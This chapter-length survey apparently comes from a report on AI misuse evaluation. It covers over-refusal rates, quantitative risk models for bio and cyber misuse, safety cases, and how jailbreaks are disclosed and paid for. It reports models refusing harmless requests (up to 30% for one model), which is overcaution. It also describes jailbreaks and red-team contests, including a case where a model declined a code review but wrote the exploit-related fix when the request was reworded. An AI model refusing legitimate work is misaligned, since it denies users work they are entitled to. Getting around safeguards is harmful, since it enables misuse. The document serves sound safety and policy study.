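A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests a model refuses. They usually write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count the refusals. An early public set, XSTest (2023), has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Testing both kinds shows whether a model can tell them apart or just refuses less often.

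OpenAI's results for biology show why the two errors belong side by side. The middle column gives the share of severe requests to which the model gave no unsafe answer, and the last column gives the share of harmless requests that it didn't wrongly refuse:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
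| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused 30% of harmless requests, up from 15%. By GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals had fallen to about 1%, but unsafe answers to severe requests had risen from 3.9% to 5.7%. Readers need both rates to judge OpenAI's progress since GPT-5.4.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get refusals, because test designers choose difficult cases. Measurements on real traffic, such as Anthropic's for its classifiers, are better for this, although their averages hide differences between users.

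OpenAI's figures also cover only the model's own refusals. The programs around the model can block answers the model would have given. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. To measure over-refusal properly, testers have to send harmless requests through the whole system.

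Researchers also have to decide which refusals are mistakes. A virologist may have a good reason to want help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, but OpenAI restricts such help to approved organisations. Its test of harmless requests covers low-risk work, so a refusal like this wouldn't lower the 98.9% score. Outside researchers could measure how often this happens by asking working scientists to submit questions from their own projects and recording how many the system blocks.

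## Estimating misuse risk and arguing that it is low enough

The risk from a jailbreak that takes an expert six hours to find depends heavily on who would use it and what they could do with the answers. To judge that risk, researchers have to combine test results with estimates of things that model tests can't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

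### Starting from a threat profile

Researchers write a threat profile for each kind of cyberattack and analyse it separately, because "cyberattacks" is too broad a category to assess as a whole. A fraudster who sends phishing emails and a state that sabotages a power station need different help from a model, face different defences and cause different damage.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for such an analysis. They had open-weight models in mind, but most of the steps apply to closed models too:

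1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing harm and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, including with AI.
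6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They argue that none of the six could show on its own that open models increase the risk, not that the studies were wrong. For example, an open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but much of that information is also on the internet.

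They then worked through two cases themselves. They concluded that open image generators had clearly added to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person, and it can run on a phone. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance. Models have become far better at hacking since early 2024, so the analysis of this second case needs redoing.

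The result also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Suppose each new model raises a risk by 10% over the model before it. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰). A developer that only compares its model with the latest rival would miss most of that increase.

### A simple risk model

The simplest way to turn a threat profile into a number is to multiply four estimates:

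expected harm per year = people able to try × chance that each tries × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst does this once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. All the figures below are invented. The last column shows how the result for the world with the model changes when one input varies across its plausible range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Without the model | With the model | Plausible range with the model | Expected harm per year across that range |
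|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | $30–120 million |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | $6–600 million |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 1% to 9% | $20–180 million |
| Harm per success | $1 billion | $1 billion | $300 million to $3 billion | $18–180 million |

Without the model, one person tries each year and has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. With it, two people try each year and each has a 3% chance, so the expected harm is $60 million. The marginal risk is $50 million a year.

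Most of the uncertainty comes from the chance that each person tries, which researchers can't learn by testing the model. An uplift study measures only the chance of success. If the ranges are 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale and the inputs vary independently, the high end of the final estimate is about 320 times the low end. An uplift study that showed the chance of success to be exactly 3% would reduce that ratio only to about 210.

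The ratio of the risk with the model to the risk without it is easier to estimate. If the model doesn't change how many people want to attack, it multiplies the risk by six whether one person in a million tries or one in 10,000. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that a model makes an attack much more likely without knowing whether the expected harm is $6 million or $600 million.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a similar model for attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He considered a future AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps to plan an attack. He estimated that, without further protections, this AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4%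 without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, overlap a good deal. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

Righetti also found that the inputs can reinforce each other. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who attempt an attack to one in a million left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. If a model makes an attack easier and more people try it as a result, an analyst who considers only the first effect could badly underestimate the risk. Righetti lists the share of people who would turn to such an attack among his weakest inputs.

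### Modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks

Hacking is a better subject for this kind of modelling because attacks are common and leave some records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who steal secrets. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

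To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 hacking tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. An attack works only if every step does, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success. Modest help at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% at each of three steps, the chance of completing all three rises from 12.5% to 21.6%.

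To connect these inputs to benchmark scores, the researchers asked security specialists questions such as how likely a criminal gang is to complete a certain step if it uses a model that can solve a certain CyBench puzzle. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. Each gave a best guess and a range, discussed disagreements with the others and then answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required about 50 estimates from each specialist. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a Claude model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

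Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of autumn 2025, and it rose most for amateur phishing. Estimated risk was higher still for an AI that could solve every task in the team's two benchmarks. The best models have since saturated CyBench, so the higher estimate is now the relevant one for that benchmark. No single input explained the increase across all the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because Claude predicted that the tools of the time would hinder skilled hackers, but probably also because it expressed uncertainty incorrectly. It often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowers the estimated risk by giving too little weight to rare, very large losses. For example, if an attack costs the victim $1 million nine times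 in ten and $100 million the tenth time, the average loss is $10.9 million. An estimator who forgets the rare case and answers $1 million makes the risk seem about 90% lower, although the attacks haven't changed.

The researchers used the ransomware scenario to compare Claude with the human specialists. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The specialists estimated a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times Claude's estimate. The specialists also made mistakes. One estimated a value for the world with AI that was a third of the starting value, apparently because they had ignored the starting value.

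Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed attackers could get past a model's safeguards, and they didn't model how defenders would respond. The comparisons between scenarios are probably more reliable than the dollar figures, though Claude's tendencies affected the comparisons too.

### Asking experts for the answer directly

Large epidemics caused by people are too rare for records to help much, so researchers have also asked experts for overall probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would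 change under various conditions. These are the specialists' median answers:

| Condition | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to the specialists, the protections would remove about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This estimate assumes a demanding set of measures, in which leading models have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the major economies require DNA companies to check both customers and orders. It therefore can't show what safeguards would achieve if capable open-weight models were available. It is also based on the specialists' opinion rather than a test of the measures.

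Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast therefore implied a risk of 1.5% a year.

A later survey suggests that experts didn't take it literally. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Although o3 had passed the virology test by then, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was still 0.3%. The people and the exact question were different, so the comparison is rough. But a high test score probably seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it and no disaster had followed.

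The same group overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. They expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI, but fewer than 7% did in either case. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% with the internet alone and 40% with AI. After learning the results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. So experts underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and overestimated how useful they would be to beginners, and a forecast that links test scores to epidemics depends on both judgments.

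Forecasts of common crimes are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's annual figures will show which path is closer, but not how much AI contributed to the losses.

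### A safety case for safeguards

A developer that relies on safeguards needs to estimate how much they reduce the risk. It can present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two types of safety case for misuse. The developer argues either that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous (an "inability" case) or that protections keep a capable model from causing harm (a "control" case).

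*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer of a closed model. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, then argues that the model won't exceed it.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask. A red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. The developer adds time to a tester's score for each ban they would have received, rather than actually banning their accounts. The added time is based on how long a separate team needs to obtain new accounts. The result is a curve, E(r), which gives the time someone must spend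 evading safeguards to get answers to r requests.

The developer puts that curve into a risk model:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards affect p(t) by making everything take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, then

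p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but only after spending the extra time E(r). The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why delay matters. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. An attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so the work takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days.

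| | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work needed | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Attackers who persist that long | 4% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected harm per year | $40 million | $500 million | $100 million |

The model adds $460 million of expected harm without safeguards and $60 million with them. The safeguards remove most of the added risk because most attackers give up, though attacks remain possible.

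If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in six hours and then use it for every request, the safeguards delay the attacker by six hours instead of 40 days, and nearly all of the $460 million in expected harm returns. The developer then has to notice the jailbreak and fix it before many attackers can finish.

The case therefore includes a promise that the developer will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. The red team keeps working after release and watches the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Risk rose gradually because attackers still needed time to carry out their attacks, and with the simulation's example settings it took three months to pass the limit. A one-month response would be fast enough in that scenario, but not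 against an attack that takes only a few days.

The full argument has these parts:

1. The model could push this kind of harm above the limit only by helping novices along the route the developer analysed.
2. The red team is at least as capable as those novices, so its results don't overstate how well the safeguards work.
3. Even if the safeguards failed today, the risk would stay below the limit for the next month.
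4. The developer will act within that month, and will otherwise keep the safeguards in place.

If all four are true, the residual risk stays below the limit. The developer can support the second with evidence about the testers' skill, pay and independence.

The weakest assumption is probably the risk model's fixed number of attempts. Expected harm is proportional to that number, no red team can measure it, and a widely shared jailbreak could encourage more people to try. Righetti's results suggest that this combination is particularly dangerous. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can allow for this by choosing cautious values. But nobody knows how high a cautious number of attempts should be, and they acknowledge that overly cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

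### Capability thresholds and reporting standards

In 2023 METR proposed a simpler approach that doesn't require estimating the number of attackers. Under what METR called a responsible scaling policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections and regularly tests its models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the developer must strengthen its protections or stop until it can.

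An advantage of thresholds is that outsiders can check whether a model has passed a test, whereas nobody can check an estimate of the number of would-be attackers. Murray and colleagues object that without measuring risk, a developer can't say how much its protections reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. They also object that testing abilities separately doesn't show how those abilities combine in an attack.

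Developers can combine the two approaches by using a risk model to help choose the threshold, and then they only need to test for it. One of Righetti's thresholds, which a randomised trial could test, is that an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates can make an influenza virus. But a trial on that scale would be slow and expensive, so developers will probably keep using cheaper tests that are harder to interpret.

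Outsiders can assess either approach only if developers report details such as how well human experts did and how the testers counted refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemistry and biology benchmark tests, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), graded three reports from spring 2025. A good grade shows that the developer described its test clearly, but the test may still be a poor measure of real danger.

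### False precision

Critics can reasonably say that a figure such as 1.5% makes a guess look like a measurement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that researchers need both a sound account of how a model could increase biological risk and a robust way to test that account before they can say confidently whether it does. Risk models can supply the account, but nobody can test the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first answers on outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread that the median of 0.3% doesn't show. Structured models don't guarantee agreement either. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

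The usual reply is that developers have to decide whether to release a model anyway, and that their decisions imply numbers even if nobody writes them down. In the invented example with four inputs, the model adds $50 million of expected harm a year if one capable person in 100,000 tries. A developer that sets a limit of $100 million a year and releases this model is assuming that fewer than one in 50,000 will try. A terrorism expert can dispute that figure if the developer publishes it, but has nothing specific to challenge if the developer says only that the risk is "acceptable".

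The reply is a convincing reason to publish the estimates, but they still aren't accurate enough to settle every decision. If the risk stays below the developer's limit even with the most pessimistic plausible inputs, the exact figures hardly matter. They do matter in the invented example, because the plausible range for the share of people who try puts the added harm between $5 million and $500 million, and the limit is $100 million. More tests of the model would not narrow that range. The developer would have to add protections until even the high estimate was below the limit, or admit that it was releasing the model based on a guess about how many people would try to do harm.

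## Reporting flaws and deciding what to publish

A developer that promises to fix jailbreaks within a month first has to learn about them. Outside researchers find many of them and must decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much to publish.

Software companies usually handle security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, agrees on a delay with the company, and publishes once a fix is available. These steps are harder to follow with an AI model, as a case from June 2026 shows.

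### One flaw from discovery to repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

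Whoever receives a report like this has to reproduce the flaw. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next, whereas the same input usually triggers the same software bug. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing it fail every time, and might then dismiss the report. Researchers should therefore say how many times they tried the jailbreak and how often it worked.

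The developer also has to judge how serious the flaw is. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers no ability unique to its newest models. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the White House's report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request and without pay. Willison (2026) quotes her account in The Atlantic that Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it, which she called "the model working as intended". Anthropic had an interest in a low rating and chose the expert, but other researchers can repeat its comparison with older models.

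AI companies had no agreed scale for such judgements, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft rates hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
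- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The first question is about marginal risk. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate 0 today. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity, because a secret technique scores 0 on the fourth question and a public one scores the maximum.

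Someone then has to find out which other developers' models have the same flaw. In ordinary software, a flaw in a shared component can affect hundreds of products, but each company can look up whether it uses that component. Jailbreaks often transfer between models that have no code in common, so the only way to find out whether a model is vulnerable is to try the jailbreak on it.

Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. Unlike a software patch, which usually removes the faulty code, this leaves the model able to do what it did before if someone gets past the classifier. Fixes like this are hard to verify because a jailbreak that fails in repeated tests may still work occasionally, and a reworded version may work more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on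 30 June.

The last decision is how long to wait before publishing. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, though the date also depends on when a patch comes out. The delay could be shorter for a closed model, because the developer's fix reaches every user at once. There may be no good time to publish a flaw in an open-weight model, because a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

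### Where researchers can send a report

Many outsiders never reach the point of agreeing on a delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Both authors test safeguards themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

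SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak there, with redacted evidence that one of its models had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

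Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence.

Researchers who do find a reporting channel face inconsistent forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the researcher had accessed it, details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. The paper found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

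### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a remedy in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them summarise it (Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*). Its first part is a standard flaw report with these main fields:

- the system concerned
- the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
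- the policies it violates
- tags that help the recipient set priorities
- for bad answers, how often they appear in response to relevant prompts

The paper also supplies legal wording that developers can adopt to promise a safe harbour. It recommends that they pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security holes, and let researchers report anonymously and stay involved while the developer works on a fix. It proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and send them to every affected company, including those that build products on someone else's model.

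In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free online form that puts part of this into practice. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the site produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who should get it.

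One intended recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's staff will review reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and, where appropriate, give a flaw an identification number in the standard public catalogue.

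FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. At its launch, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and FLARE-AI can't make a developer respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house with a larger role. It would grade each jailbreak, set the delay, pay the finder from a fund supported by developers, and publish how long each company took to fix its flaws.

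Developers already exchange some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member companies have shared collections of jailbreaks with each other. This helps with flaws that affect several members, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies share.

### Bounties and their terms

The companies with the best reporting channels also pay for jailbreaks. In one early Anthropic contest, participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions despite a prototype of the company's classifiers. VentureBeat reported that nearly 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours competing for a possible $15,000, or about $5 per hour of their combined work, and that none succeeded on all ten questions.

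Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Because the two contests tested different versions of the system, they can't show whether opening the second one to the public explains the different results, but they do show that a developer should conclude little from one failed attack.

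Anthropic and OpenAI now both run continuous bounty programmes for biology. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. OpenAI's programme for conventional security flaws pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Researchers can also compete outside these programmes, for example in Gray Swan's contest, which offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

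Participants in the biology programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant could warn another developer that a jailbreak also works on its model.

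The companies have good reason to protect the test questions and any jailbreak that still works. It is harder to justify never disclosing that someone found a jailbreak and the company fixed it, since that information would help outsiders judge how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic is more open in its programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, which pays nothing but lets anyone submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once both sides agree on timing, and report the same flaw to other companies.

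### How much to publish

The same question arises for benchmarks, experiments and safeguards. Researchers could show that TAR and RepNoise were weaker than their inventors had claimed because the inventors had released their models. An attacker can use a released model or method too. NIST recommends that developers publish as much detail about their tests as they can without creating risks to public safety, and as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. It doesn't say how to find that point. Researchers have tried several compromises:

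| Approach | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the most dangerous items | WMDP's creators kept 122 biology questions private | Others can't check the withheld items |
| Restrict access to a dataset | WMDP's creators release one part only to registered applicants | Someone has to vet applicants, and a recipient can leak the data |
| Publish only summary results | FAR.AI reports what it costs to break each model | Readers can compare models but can't repeat the attack |
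| Delay the details | A researcher waits for the developer's fix | A slow developer can prolong the delay |
| Tell only governments | Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks | The public can't judge whether officials respond sensibly |

The Fable 5 case illustrates the last drawback. The government shut down a widely used model because of a report that most experts couldn't read, and one of the few independent opinions came from someone Anthropic had shown the report to.

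Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue for openness on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without widespread testing nobody else will know the flaws exist. Publication also lets other developers check their own models and puts pressure on a company that ignores private reports. The case for restraint is that finding a jailbreak can take an expert many hours, while using a published one may take only copying and pasting, so publication lets people use jailbreaks they could not have found themselves.

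Whether private reporting or publication is safer depends largely on how many attackers already know the method. Suppose five criminal groups know a jailbreak, and a developer who hears of it privately takes 90 days to fix it. The groups can use it for a total of 5 × 90 = 450 group-days. If the researcher publishes it instead, 500 groups know it, but the embarrassed developer fixes it in 10 days. That makes 5,000 group-days, so the private report is much safer. If 200 groups had known the method from the start, the private report would have allowed 18,000 group-days, and publication would have been safer.

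FAR.AI's results suggest that both situations occur. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some components of its successful jailbreaks were on public sites that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were so easy to find that keeping them secret does very little to protect that model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so one for either model would be worth much more to an attacker.

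Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise for disclosing jailbreaks. Researchers would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would end the permanent silence that bounty programmes impose. A skilled attacker might still reconstruct the method from a general description, particularly if the developer's fix is narrow.

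Delaying publication gives a developer time to block a jailbreak, but it is much less useful for dangerous biological information. Nobody can patch a published method for making a virus more dangerous, so waiting 90 days to release it only postpones the harm. Researchers have to withhold such details indefinitely or share them only with people they have vetted.

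## How outside research enters guidelines and company practice

Research findings, whether published or shared privately, change guidelines and company practice only if someone acts on them. People drafting a guideline can cite the work or accept a researcher's comment on a draft. A developer can report an outsider's test in a system card or copy an outsider's method. Contracts and laws can also require a developer to work with outsiders.

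It is often hard to tell whether outside research caused a change in guidelines or company practice. A developer that names an outsider's test in a system card has used it. A change that merely resembles the research, or comes soon after it, is weaker evidence of influence, because several people may have had the same idea, or the developer may have had it first.

### Citations in the NIST guideline

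NIST's misuse guideline, AI 800-1, cites a lot of outside research. The clearest case of influence is probably the safe harbour that Longpre and his co-authors proposed in March 2024, under which developers would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or restrict their accounts. Four months later, NIST recommended both promises in the first draft of the guideline, citing the paper in the same sentence.

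Drafters don't always follow the work they cite. In the first draft, they told developers to set a risk threshold, a level of risk the developer considers unacceptable, for each threat profile, and cited a GovAI paper on risk thresholds. GovAI staff then used the same paper to argue for a change. Schuett and colleagues wrote that risk estimates were still too unreliable for deciding whether a developer should release a model. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

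### What changed between the two drafts

NIST published the second draft on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new draft adds an appendix on measuring misuse risk, one on chemical and biological dangers, and one on cyber dangers. It also puts more weight on marginal risk, suits developers of open models better, and gives advice to actors other than developers. The two sentences on academics and external researchers are new in this draft. In the July 2024 draft, NIST mentioned evaluators, civil society and government agencies in passing but gave academics no role of their own.

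Some of these changes match requests from universities and nonprofits. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent a comment in September 2024 (Princeton CITP, 2024), as did GovAI staff. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, submitted a joint comment with Data & Society, a research institute.

| Request on the first draft | Who asked | What the second draft contains |
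|---|---|---|
| Focus on marginal risk when deciding on release | Princeton CITP | The whole guideline now applies to marginal risk, though the practices on release don't use the term |
| Strengthen defences where attacks land, such as on social media | Princeton CITP | New examples of protections outside the model, such as screening DNA orders and filtering out fraud |
| Mention physical security | GovAI staff | Added to the planning practice |
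| Use thresholds based on a model's abilities | GovAI staff | Developers match expected abilities to protections, and no longer set a risk threshold for each threat profile |
| Put subject experts on red teams | CDT and Data & Society | Relevant expertise is now one factor in choosing a team |
| Recommend safety cases | GovAI staff | Not included |
| Cover AI agents in monitoring after release | GovAI staff | Not included |
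| Include near misses in incident reports | GovAI staff | Not included |
| Cover bias and discrimination | CDT and Data & Society | Not included |

The matches don't prove that any particular comment caused a change, because NIST didn't say which comments it had acted on. For example, NIST had already told developers in the first draft to assess marginal risk by comparing a model with the other tools an attacker could use, and had cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper on open models. Kapoor also signed the Princeton comment, so his work could have influenced the second draft through the paper, the comment or both. Other commenters may also have asked for the same thing.

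A request can also match a practice that was already in the guidelines. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report incidents of misuse. NIST's second draft includes one, but it was already in the first draft. Someone who compared only the request and the second draft would wrongly credit the think tank for it.

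Commenters' claims about their own influence call for similar caution. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, states that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. CDT more modestly wrote that the second draft incorporated several of its themes. CDT also accepted that one document couldn't cover every risk, so it stopped pressing for this one to cover bias and discrimination.

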